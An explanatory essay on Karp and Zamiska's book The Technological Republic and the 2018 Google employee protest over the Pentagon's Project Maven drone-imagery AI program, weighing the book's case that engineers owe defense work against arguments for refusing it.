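# The Technological Republic on Engineers Who Refuse Defense Work, and the Google Protest over Project Maven

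## Project Maven and the 2018 protest at Google

*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, argues that American software engineers have an obligation to help defend their country. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, which builds software for defense and intelligence agencies and commercial customers, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. Their main example of engineers rejecting that obligation is a protest at Google in the spring of 2018. Thousands of employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense program that applies machine learning to drone footage, and Google's management decided to let the contract expire.

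### What the Pentagon set up

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted the Pentagon to get usable intelligence from its enormous stores of data faster. He first assigned the team to work on video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to organize the labeling of data, develop or buy algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect objects in the video, classify them, and raise alerts. If that worked, the team would bring similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence. The memo does not contain the words "target" or "weapon".

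The Pentagon chose drone video deliberately. According to Gregory Allen, a national security analyst who followed the program closely, AI experts had advised it to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm (Allen, 2017). Drone video seemed to qualify. A single aircraft produced many terabytes a day, and most of the footage was never watched, even though a team of analysts worked around the clock. Much of their work was counting cars and people on screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide.

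Project Maven's harmless first task does not settle what the program was for. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Drew Cukor, the Marine Corps colonel who led the team, told a technology conference in 2017 that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects." He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon." Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson later interviewed Cukor for a 2026 book on the program. An excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, says that he and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Google's employees did not have this account in 2018 and had to rely on the Pentagon's public statements and whatever their own managers told them.

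### What the software did, and Google's share of it

To build the system, people first labeled stored images by hand, more than 150,000 of them for the first training sets by Allen's count. Engineers then trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from labeled examples, to recognize the same things in new footage. Cukor's team started with 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against ISIS. Analysts who knew drone video well tried early versions, and the developers made changes based on their feedback.

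The trained software classified the objects it recognized in the video. Kate Conger, one of the two Gizmodo reporters who broke the story of Google's involvement, told the public radio program On the Media that the software labels a house as a house, a car as a car and a person as a person. It then flagged points of interest for a human analyst, who still had to judge whether a flagged object mattered, work out what it was doing there and turn the answer into intelligence that a commander could use. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before.

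The software did not fire weapons or choose targets, but it was used close to the people who made those decisions. Allen, who admired the program, pointed out that the stakes are low when an algorithm counts cars, but that analysts can use the same footage to determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore a lawful target. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the Pentagon had announced that analysts were using Maven's output for drone strikes against ISIS.

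Google won its share of the work in September 2017, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia. The work relied on TensorFlow, Google's library for building machine-learning systems, which anyone can download for free. Some at Google defended the work by arguing that the company could not deny the Pentagon something it gave to everybody. Conger called that argument a red herring, since Google had accepted a contract worth millions of dollars to make the software work for the military.

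Google's internal documents support her account. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline showing that a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers kept refining it with the military, including its user interface. The work centered on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects, and the team was considering "more challenging use-cases" that the customer had raised. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* reports that Gizmodo found, in other emails, a plan for a system that would let an analyst click on a building and see everything associated with it. The analysts at Beale were not due to start testing until June 2018, so the algorithms already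 in the field in December 2017 probably came from other contractors.

### From a mailing list to a petition

Google had not told most of its staff about the project. Under the contract, neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and in September 2017 Google executives discussed by email how long the project would stay secret. Aileen Black, of the defense sales team, thought the news would get out eventually and wanted Google to release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried about headlines on AI weapons and called the subject "red meat to the media," and Google made no announcement.

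In late February 2018 someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron (2018) made it public on 6 March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* and reported that employees were divided. Some were outraged that Google would offer its resources for drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about how people build and use machine learning. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, and concern spread. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, described the discovery as "a watershed moment" in an account on the site of the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social effects of AI.

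Google answered that the work was harmless. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons. Google described the software accurately but left the strikes out of its account of what the software was for. An analyst who finds a truck with the help of an algorithm may pass its position to someone who destroys it, and only the first of those steps is "non-offensive."

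An open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made much the same point. The text reproduced by IT-Online acknowledged that Greene had ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications" but replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to assist with those tasks. The letter opened with the sentence that later commentators quote most, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and gave reasons ranging from moral responsibility to recruitment. It also warned that the contract would place Google among companies like Raytheon, General Dynamics and Palantir.

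The letter contained two demands:

1. Google should cancel Project Maven immediately.
2. Google should write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology."

Google could have met the first demand by dropping one small subcontract. The second was much broader. It would have bound the company permanently, regardless of the war or the enemy, and "warfare technology" could include much more than weapons.

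In *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) of The New York Times reported on 4 April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. A company spokesman objected that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. That may be true of the first 3,100, but about 900 more employees signed in the six weeks after the company made its case in public, bringing the total above 4,000 by 16 May (Common Dreams, 2018).

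About a dozen Google employees resigned. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, relayed the news from Gizmodo on 14 May. One departing employee told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google. Engadget later wrote that "dozens" had quit, but this looks like a mistake, since the contemporary reports that give a closer figure agree on roughly twelve. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* also lists Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and concerns about diversity among the factors in the resignations.

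In the spring of 2018 the protest was overwhelmingly confined to Google, and support from outside was uneven. More than 700 academics signed their own letter asking Google to end the contract and commit to developing no military technology. The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of employees from across the industry, started a petition asking Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay away from Pentagon contracts too. *Tech workers revolt* (Eaves, 2018) notes that the petition had 199 signatures on 30 April, against a target of 200.

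### Nine million dollars or 250 million

Greene had also told employees that the contract was small, "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published the emails that undercut her claim. Black had written the previous September that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and that as the program grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year."

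The Intercept read the last figure as the annual revenue that Google expected from military drone AI, but Black's sentence could also refer to the Pentagon's budget for the whole program, of which Google would get some part. Even the modest figure in her email, $15 million, is well above the $9 million that employees heard about. The executives also plainly saw the deal as the start of a larger line of business, as some employees suspected. Black tied it to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, where a single contract worth $10 billion over ten years was coming up for bids. She called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification, which came along with Maven, "priceless."

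### What Google agreed to

On 1 June 2018, Greene announced at the cloud division's weekly staff meeting that Google would keep working on Maven until its 18-month contract expired in March 2019 and would not seek another. The Intercept, citing several people with knowledge of the announcement, reported that the company had not committed to giving up other military contracts involving AI. According to Gizmodo's sources, Greene said the reason for the decision was that the backlash had been bad for the company. She said Google had pursued the contract when it was actively looking for military work.

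Retellings tend to make Google's withdrawal sound more sudden than it was. The Quillette review (2025) of Karp and Zamiska's book says that Google "abruptly" stopped work and "swiftly" terminated its contract. In fact, employees asked for immediate cancellation, but Google kept working for nine more months and then let the contract lapse. Anderson's *Valley Pique*, another review of the book, correctly says that Google "would not renew" the contract. It also says that the company "caved," which is a fair enough judgment of the employees' influence on the decision.

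The policy came a week later. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported on 7 June that Google had published a set of AI principles after months of internal debate over Maven. The text from Google sets out seven objectives, among them that AI should be socially beneficial, tested for safety and accountable to people. It then names four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

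- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with an allowance for cases where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else whose principal purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

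Directly below the list, Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas." It named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to actively look for more.

The principles fell far short of the signers' second demand, that neither Google nor its contractors ever build warfare technology. Google ruled out only weapons and technologies close to weapons, and it kept the right to decide what counted. It had left Maven because of pressure from its employees, but the principles it then wrote probably would not have excluded the project. The software's principal purpose was to sort video, a use Google had insisted since March was non-offensive. One could argue that helping an analyst find a target "directly facilitates" injury, but nothing in the text obliged Google to accept that argument.

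As the contract neared its end, it became clear that Google's principles ruled out little. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. The principles allowed for this kind of distinction, since reviewers were supposed to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Walker added that the company was still exploring work with the military.

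The protest still changed Google's conduct for some years. Fortune (2026) judged that it had made the company warier of helping the US defense industry than its written principles required, and that this wariness had faded by the time Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

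## The book's argument against refusing military work

Karp and Zamiska treat the Google protest as a symptom of a larger change in Silicon Valley. In their account, the industry grew by working for the American military, then turned to online shopping, photo-sharing apps and social media, and its engineers lost any sense that they owed the country anything. They want to restore that sense of duty, and they argue that the engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation."

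### An arms race in software

Karp had published much of the case before the book came out. In a guest essay for The New York Times, Karp (2023) answered people who wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, more than 33,000 of whom had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt. He granted that their worries were "not unjustified," and he wanted guardrails on the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control. But he argued that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technologies with military uses, and that hesitating would harm the United States.

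The book's argument draws on Thomas Schelling, a game theorist who studied threats and bargaining during the Cold War. Schelling argued that if a country can hurt its rivals, and they believe it would, it can often get what it wants without fighting. A country that falls behind in weapons therefore loses bargaining power long before any war starts. Karp and Zamiska give American military supremacy some of the credit for nearly a century without a war between great powers, and they expect AI weapons, such as swarms of cheap drones, to deter such wars next. They want a new Manhattan Project for military AI, and complain that the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 percent of a proposed budget of $886 billion.

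The purpose of that project would be to "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated AI for the battlefield. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, calls this a dream because China has the resources and talent to compete, and because earlier predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority turned out to be wishful thinking. Karp's own premise that rivals will proceed whatever America does also implies that exclusive control is not possible. The remaining argument, that America should not fall behind, is reasonable but more modest.

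Software is also hard to use as a deterrent because the kind of threat Schelling describes works only if the other side anticipates the harm. A rival can count missiles but cannot easily judge how good a targeting program is, and demonstrating the program might help the rival find a defense.

### The engineer and the Marine

The arms race explains why the country might need the software, but not why any particular engineer should write it. In the 2023 essay, Karp complained that many engineers will build algorithms to place ads on social media but "will not build software for the U.S. Marines." He feared that their views had drifted from those of the American public.

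Karp and Zamiska also try to explain why engineers refuse. They write that the most capable programmers have never lived through a war or a serious social upheaval, and they suspect that many avoid military work because they fear their friends' disapproval and find it safer to build another app. They also point to OpenAI, which prohibited "military and warfare" uses when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 but willingly served companies selling consumer goods. OpenAI changed course in early 2024, and protesters soon gathered outside its San Francisco office.

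*The Technological Republic* also argues that engineers owe their country a debt. Karp wrote that Silicon Valley's fortunes exist because of a nation that "in many cases made their rise possible," and that the Valley's engineers still decline to support the state that protected them. According to the book, Fairchild Camera and Instrument began building reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites in the late 1950s, and for a time after the Second World War all of the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. The book also accuses engineers of free-riding by enjoying military protection while bearing none of its burdens.

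The arguments about debt and the arms race leave open what an engineer should do about a war that she thinks is wrong. The book answers that question in a chapter called "Building a Better Rifle." Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a list of 22 points that the company drew from the book, summarizes the answer by saying that when a Marine wants a better rifle, "we should build it," and that software is no different. The country can keep debating whether to send the Marine abroad, but once it has sent him, its commitment to him should not depend on that debate. On this view, an engineer who thinks the war is a mistake should take that up with voters and politicians, and keep writing the software.

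Karp had made a more constitutional version of the argument in The Washington Post in 2019, writing that elected representatives and judges should decide public policy, not "unelected engineers running global businesses." According to TriplePundit, he said of Google, "The U.S. Marine serves; the Silicon Valley executives walk." Michael Posner of New York University's business school replied that companies like Palantir also decide whom they do business with, and have an obligation to address the harm that follows. Posner is right. A company that sells to the military is also making a choice, and its engineers are unelected too.

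The rifle is a well-chosen example because it protects the person who carries it, but not all military software protects its user. Maven in 2018 served analysts who were often far from the fighting, and it is much harder to identify a Marine who would have been worse off without it. The word "we" also blurs the difference between a country's duty and an individual engineer's. A country can owe its soldiers good equipment without every capable engineer owing them her labor, just as it can owe them good surgeons without faulting each doctor who chooses dermatology.

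The book's own story of soldiers asking for software only partly supports its argument. According to Econlib, American forces in Afghanistan used Palantir's program in 2012 to anticipate the location of roadside bombs, and special forces teams became committed supporters. Engineers were eager to help those soldiers, but procurement officials kept the better software from them. In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, an admiring review, Dessauer writes that Pentagon leaders repeatedly rejected the program in favor of an inferior system from a major contractor, and began to consider commercial alternatives only after Palantir and SpaceX had sued.

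Dessauer also notes that the book never fully explores the tension between duty and conscience. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, similarly complains that Chapter Three's seven pages are too few for the questions it raises about necessary violence and just war.

### How the authors tell the Maven story

Chapter Three also discusses the Google protest. In the adapted excerpt that The Free Press published when the book came out, Karp and Zamiska describe Maven as a system for analyzing satellite photographs and other reconnaissance imagery "to aid special forces operations around the world." More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop working on it, and two months later Google "announced it would pause its work." The passage follows Karp's 2023 essay closely, in places almost word for word.

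Google kept working on Project Maven until the contract ran out, so "pause" is wrong because it suggests that Google stopped at once and might start again. In 2023, Karp correctly called it a "decision not to renew." The excerpt also dates the protest to February 2018, about two months before the letter became public.

The claim about special forces matters more. In the essay, Karp went further and called Maven "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations." *Deprograming Patriotism*, a friendly review in Quillette, places those operations "behind enemy lines." If Google had abandoned such a system, it might well have put soldiers in danger.

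Maven was not yet critical when Google's employees protested, though it may have become so later. Lawfare reports that Maven's team got algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, but special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Air Force analysts had not yet tested Google's own product at the time of the protest.

The book's other example is Microsoft, where employees objected in 2019 to a contract to supply the Army with headsets that overlay information on what a soldier sees. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote to management. Microsoft kept the contract, and the program continued until Anduril, a defense start-up, took it over in February 2025. This is awkward evidence that refusal weakens the country, because the employees lost. Karp and Zamiska reply that executives and investors still face the threat of protest. That may be true, but contracts that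 a nervous company never bid for are hard to count, and the passage does not name one.

### From Thiel's attack to the 22 points

Palantir's leaders had been using the Google protest in their arguments since 2019. That July, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir and then its chairman, gave a speech to a conference of nationalist conservatives in Washington. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts* reported that he attacked Google for letting the Maven contract lapse while trying to bring its search engine back to China. He also wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask whether foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google, but he gave no evidence that they had. *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019) reported that the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said he and President Trump had met Google's chief executive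 and found no evidence that the company was working for the Chinese government or military.

About two weeks later, Thiel (2019) dropped the claim about spies and made a better argument in *Good for Google, Bad for America*. He wrote in The New York Times that AI is a military technology because its useful applications are mundane, such as computer vision and data analysis, and any army would want them. China's ruling party had adopted a principle of "civil-military fusion," which he said obliges researchers to share their work with the army. Google had opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017 and announced its exit from Maven the next year. It was withholding technology from the American military that it risked giving to China's. The Times first identified Thiel only as an entrepreneur and investor, and added his positions at Facebook and Palantir after publication, according to Gizmodo's *New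 York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant*.

Thiel accused one company, Google, of inconsistency, and it could have answered him by closing its Beijing lab, without doing any work for the Pentagon. Karp's argument is harder to answer. When Palantir filed to go public in August 2020, he wrote that the company seemed to share "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020). By 2023 he was asking something of every capable engineer, including those who had nothing to do with China.

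On 18 April 2026 Palantir posted its 22 points on X. The list opens with Silicon Valley's "moral debt" and covers the arms race, the rifle and the end of the atomic age, as well as opinions on crime, religion and the supposed failings of some cultures. The post drew more than 35 million views. DW's *Palantir* (2026) collected some of the reactions, including one from Cas Mudde, a scholar of populism, who called it "Technofascism pure!" Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, found some of the points "perfectly anodyne" when read without any context.

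Other critics focused on what Palantir stands to gain financially if the country accepts Karp's argument. Karp acknowledged this interest in 2023, when he wrote that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" because defense and intelligence agencies use its products for work such as target selection and mission planning. *Collective Property, Private Control*, in the London Review of Books, says the book effectively serves as "a sales brochure." Hartung expects Palantir and similar companies to receive billions of dollars in public money if the government adopts Karp's approach.

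Transformer's *Palantir’s controversy is the product* gives the most detailed version of this criticism. Palantir mostly cleans up and combines messy data, which is valuable but unglamorous, and the piece argues that the fiery talk makes this work look grander than it is. That helps prop up a share price that valued the company at roughly a hundred times its annual revenue at the end of 2025. The talk also reassures procurement officers that Palantir will not drop a contract when it becomes unpopular.

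That last point is persuasive, because a reputation for staying is worth more when a competitor has left. It also complicates the idea that the book is a sales brochure. Palantir benefited from Google's departure, and if every software company took Karp's advice, Palantir would have many more rivals for the same contracts. A commercial motive does not make an argument false, and anyone can check the book's factual claims.

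### What engineers and the public think

Karp and Zamiska write that an entire generation of software engineers "has turned its back on the nation-state." The letters from Google and Microsoft are weak evidence for that. About 4,000 people signed the Google letter, roughly one in twenty of the 80,000 or so employees that Google's parent company had at the end of 2017. Others surely agreed without signing, but a petition doesn't measure how many.

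In 2020 Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a survey of 160 AI professionals at American companies. Most were positive or neutral about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, and they were more willing when a project had a humanitarian use.

In *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ryseff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, asked respondents how comfortable they were with various scenarios in which the military might use AI. The scenarios differed in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and degree of human oversight. Respondents included staff at three Silicon Valley companies, alumni of universities with leading computer science departments, and engineers at defense contractors. The Silicon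 Valley staff were comfortable with a variety of military uses, but about a third were uncomfortable with lethal ones. Nearly nine in ten of all respondents thought that military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression.

In the surveys, a sizable minority objects to one kind of military work, the kind Karp and Zamiska most want done, but the generation as a whole has not rejected military work. The surveys are several years old, and their results depend on who chose to answer. People who dislike the Pentagon may well have ignored a questionnaire from RAND.

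The engineers' employers have become more willing to work with the military. Dessauer points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all announced collaborations with it, though he thinks the rank and file may still hesitate. A researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon after senior managers had insisted that it would not.

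Karp's other claim, that engineers have drifted from public opinion, assumes that the public supports the military. Most Americans still do. In Gallup's 2025 survey of confidence in institutions, 62 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, down from 74 percent in 2018, the year of the protest. Only small business ranked higher in 2025. But people can trust the military and still dislike AI targeting, as many of the engineers RAND surveyed apparently did, and Gallup's question doesn't show whether other Americans feel differently.

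### Maven after Google

If refusing military work leaves soldiers worse equipped, the harm should be visible in Project Maven. Palantir stepped in after Google pulled out (Fortune, 2023; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*), and the program then grew far beyond anything Google had worked on. Google's executives had expected $15 million. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines imagery with other intelligence and helps users identify targets. A year later it raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

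By 2026, Maven had provided data for numerous airstrikes in the American war against Iran, according to DW. Its purpose is to shorten the "kill chain," the process from identifying a target to attacking it. In Bateman and Manson (2026), an interview about Manson's book on the program, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, said AI was enabling American forces to strike "at unprecedented speed and scale." How well Maven performs is harder to establish because key details remain secret.

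It is hard to find soldiers whom the protest harmed. The operators in Somalia rejected Maven's software before most Google employees had heard of the project. Google's exit may have slowed the program for a while, and Google's engineers might have built something better than Palantir did, but there is no public evidence either way. Karp and Zamiska could answer that Maven survived only because Palantir did not refuse. That would be a good argument against everyone refusing, but not everyone refused in 2018.

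The protesters were right about where the program was heading. Eight years after Google called its part in Maven non-offensive, the military was using the system to find targets in Iran.

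## How tech workers and ethicists defend refusal

Anyone who defends refusal has to explain why a programmer is responsible for what a customer does with her program. Even if Google's employees were right about where Maven was heading, it doesn't follow that they were right to refuse the work. An engineer might foresee that the software would be used in military strikes and think the strikes justified, or think them wrong and blame only the people who ordered them.

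### Responsibility for what the software does

In their 2018 letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), the employees wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, Google remains responsible even if the Pentagon accepts responsibility too, and engineers who can foresee how a customer will use a program and build it anyway share responsibility for that use.

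Engineers' share of responsibility depends on how much they could foresee. The programmers who released TensorFlow to the public could not know what each user would do with it, but the Google team that visited Beale Air Force Base had met its users and was adapting the product for them.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, blurred this difference in 2019 when he defended the Army headset contract by saying Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies." *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that Microsoft had nothing to withhold, because it was developing a new product to make soldiers more lethal. The post gives the example of Louis Fieser, who developed napalm to improve flamethrowers and saw the military turn almost immediately to bombing whole areas with it. But it also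 accepts that Microsoft might, after thinking the matter through, rightly decide to build the headset, which could help soldiers tell combatants from civilians. The post therefore supports a duty to consider the consequences, and a duty to refuse only in some cases.

Professional codes of ethics support roughly the same conclusion. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, requires in its 2018 code that when a system is meant to cause harm, those responsible make sure the harm is ethically justified. The IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, asks its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Neither code forbids weapons work, but an engineer who follows the ACM's cannot leave it to her customer to decide whether the harm is justified.

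### "Someone else will build it"

Conservative columnist Marc Thiessen wrote in a 2018 piece carried by the Press Herald that Google "should be ashamed" of leaving Maven. He expected Google's competitors to "jump in to fill the vacuum." If he was right about the competitors, refusal may seem pointless.

The signers of the Google letter answered this objection poorly. They wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the project "any less risky for Google," which is a point about reputation. Microsoft employees gave a better answer in an anonymous letter in October 2018, which asked their company not to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud computing contract. They said that if another company picked up the work, they would ask its workers to refuse too. "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position," they wrote,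 as quoted in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. More than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other schools also pledged not to work for companies that fail to reject military uses of their technology.

A boycott on that scale never happened, and Palantir took over Maven. But Thiessen's prediction also weakens his complaint, because if a competitor does the job equally well, no soldier goes without the software and Google has not abandoned anyone. Refusal can do serious harm only when the substitute is late or worse, and in that case it also affects the outcome.

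Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, resigned over Maven. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that no individual can stop a large corporation from doing what it wants, but "I have the power to walk away and not contribute to it." Her claim is about her own conduct, so finding a willing replacement would not refute it. Most people would accept the same reasoning from a doctor who declines to take part in an execution.

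### What the staff signed up for

The Microsoft employees also argued that they had joined the company hoping to empower people, "not with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality." A Pentagon official had said that JEDI was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department." The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* reports that Medium, which published the letter, confirmed that Microsoft employees wrote it but did not confirm how many.

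Microsoft said in a blog post after bidding that it would supply the military, but that employees who did not want to work on a project, "for whatever reason," could look for another job inside the company. That is a decent answer to a complaint about consent. A job offer does not normally promise who the customers will be, and companies often change their business.

The complaint is stronger when the employer made a promise. Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014 on the explicit condition that nobody would use its AI for military or weapons purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, by the former research scientist Alex Turner. Researchers who joined on that understanding have a real grievance, but it doesn't extend to anyone hired after Google publicly dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

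Palantir's engineers knew they were joining a military supplier, but in May 2025, 13 former employees published a letter condemning the company's work with the Trump administration. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that they had believed in a code of conduct under which Palantir's software should protect the vulnerable. They wrote that those principles "have now been violated." Weeks earlier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for a system to track migrants in close to real time.

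Thirteen is very few for a company of 4,000, although Palantir asks most departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and many of them still own its stock. Their letter is mainly about threats to democracy at home. They had done the kind of work Karp wants engineers to do and still found something they thought the company should not build. A general duty to help defend the country doesn't settle which government projects count as defense.

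### A company with users everywhere

Academics organized the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and engineers who oppose autonomous weapons. By 25 June 2018, the letter had 1,179 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The signers argued that Google holds the email, photographs and location records of people all over the world, and that its responsibilities should match "the transnational makeup of their users." Peter Asaro, who signed the letter and studies the ethics of robotics at the New School, made the same case in a newspaper article, *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*. He asked whether a company with "intimate access to the lives of billions" should help to "bolster one country’s military dominance."

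Nobody showed that Maven used this personal data. Its engineers trained the software on labeled drone footage, and Asaro wrote only that Google's technology was "potentially" built in part on what it collects from users. The researchers reasonably asked Google to promise never to use the data for military purposes. Without the data, their argument would also apply to Boeing, which sells airliners to most of the world and fighter jets to the US Air Force. Few people think that this betrays Boeing's foreign passengers.

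In 2026, Google negotiated a contract to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. About 250 employees, most of them at DeepMind, signed a petition against crossing certain "red lines." According to Turner, who organized it, many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of "any citizens of the world," but they put this in a footnote rather than the main request to improve their chances. He now regrets leaving it out of the request. The contract Google signed mentions only domestic mass surveillance, so even on paper it offers no protection to Gemini's users outside the United States.

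### Accurate targeting and autonomous weapons

Thiessen also thought the protesters had the ethics of drone strikes backwards. He wrote that AI could prevent the accidental killing of innocent people if it helped soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians, and he asked whether Google did not want to help save those people. His question still needs an answer, even though the employees objected to giving any help with surveillance that had "potentially lethal outcomes" and had not complained about accuracy.

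The ICRAC letter raises concerns about "signature strikes," in which the military attacks people because their behavior looks from the air like that of militants, and about counting every adult man in an area as a militant. Software that recognized men perfectly would not correct that counting rule, and might help an air force apply it faster. Thiessen is right that better software could prevent a different kind of mistake, such as an analyst overlooking a child in the frame. Whether it saves lives on balance depends on which kind of mistake is more common, and on whether commanders order more strikes once finding targets becomes easier.

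The researchers also feared that Maven would lead to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They expected commanders to reduce human review as they came to trust the algorithms, and eventually to drop it. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones, which the researchers considered "a short step" from drones that kill without supervision. Laura Nolan, an engineer, also objects in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* that all software has bugs. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, described Maven to Harshaw (2018) as a way to process drone imagery so that people could understand it.

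Scharre's description was accurate in 2018, but the researchers were making a prediction, and part of it has come true. According to Turner, the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marines. It is much less clear that software like Maven's led to this, since a military that wanted autonomous drones would have paid for image recognition anyway. A DeepMind researcher who opposes Google's contract told Fortune that today's large language models, which include Gemini, are too big and slow to run on a drone, and that the danger is the precedent for later systems.

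### Secrecy and the elected government

In late 2017 a colleague told Laura Nolan that her team would have to help build data centers cut off from outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. When she asked why, she was told it was for Project Maven. She could not discuss it with anyone outside Google, and the colleagues she told didn't believe her. Nolan says that engineers often work on one piece of a system without knowing what the whole is for, and that secrecy makes this worse. The Microsoft employees had the same worry about JEDI, asking in an extract in Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* how workers will know whether their work aids "profiling, surveillance, or killing."

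Employees can play a part that voters cannot. The public learned of Google's role in Maven only because people inside the company talked about it. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organize the protest, said in AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* that if Google had been able to do the work without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line."

Karp's objection that unelected engineers should not decide public policy is most persuasive here. Microsoft put it more gently in its blog post, noting that the executive branch, Congress and the courts control the American military, and that a company that leaves the market has less say in how the military uses new technology. In a blunter editorial, The Washington Times (2018) conceded that Americans "can’t be required to contribute to projects they find morally objectionable," but feared a "rogue programmer" who stops maintaining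 a system troops depend on.

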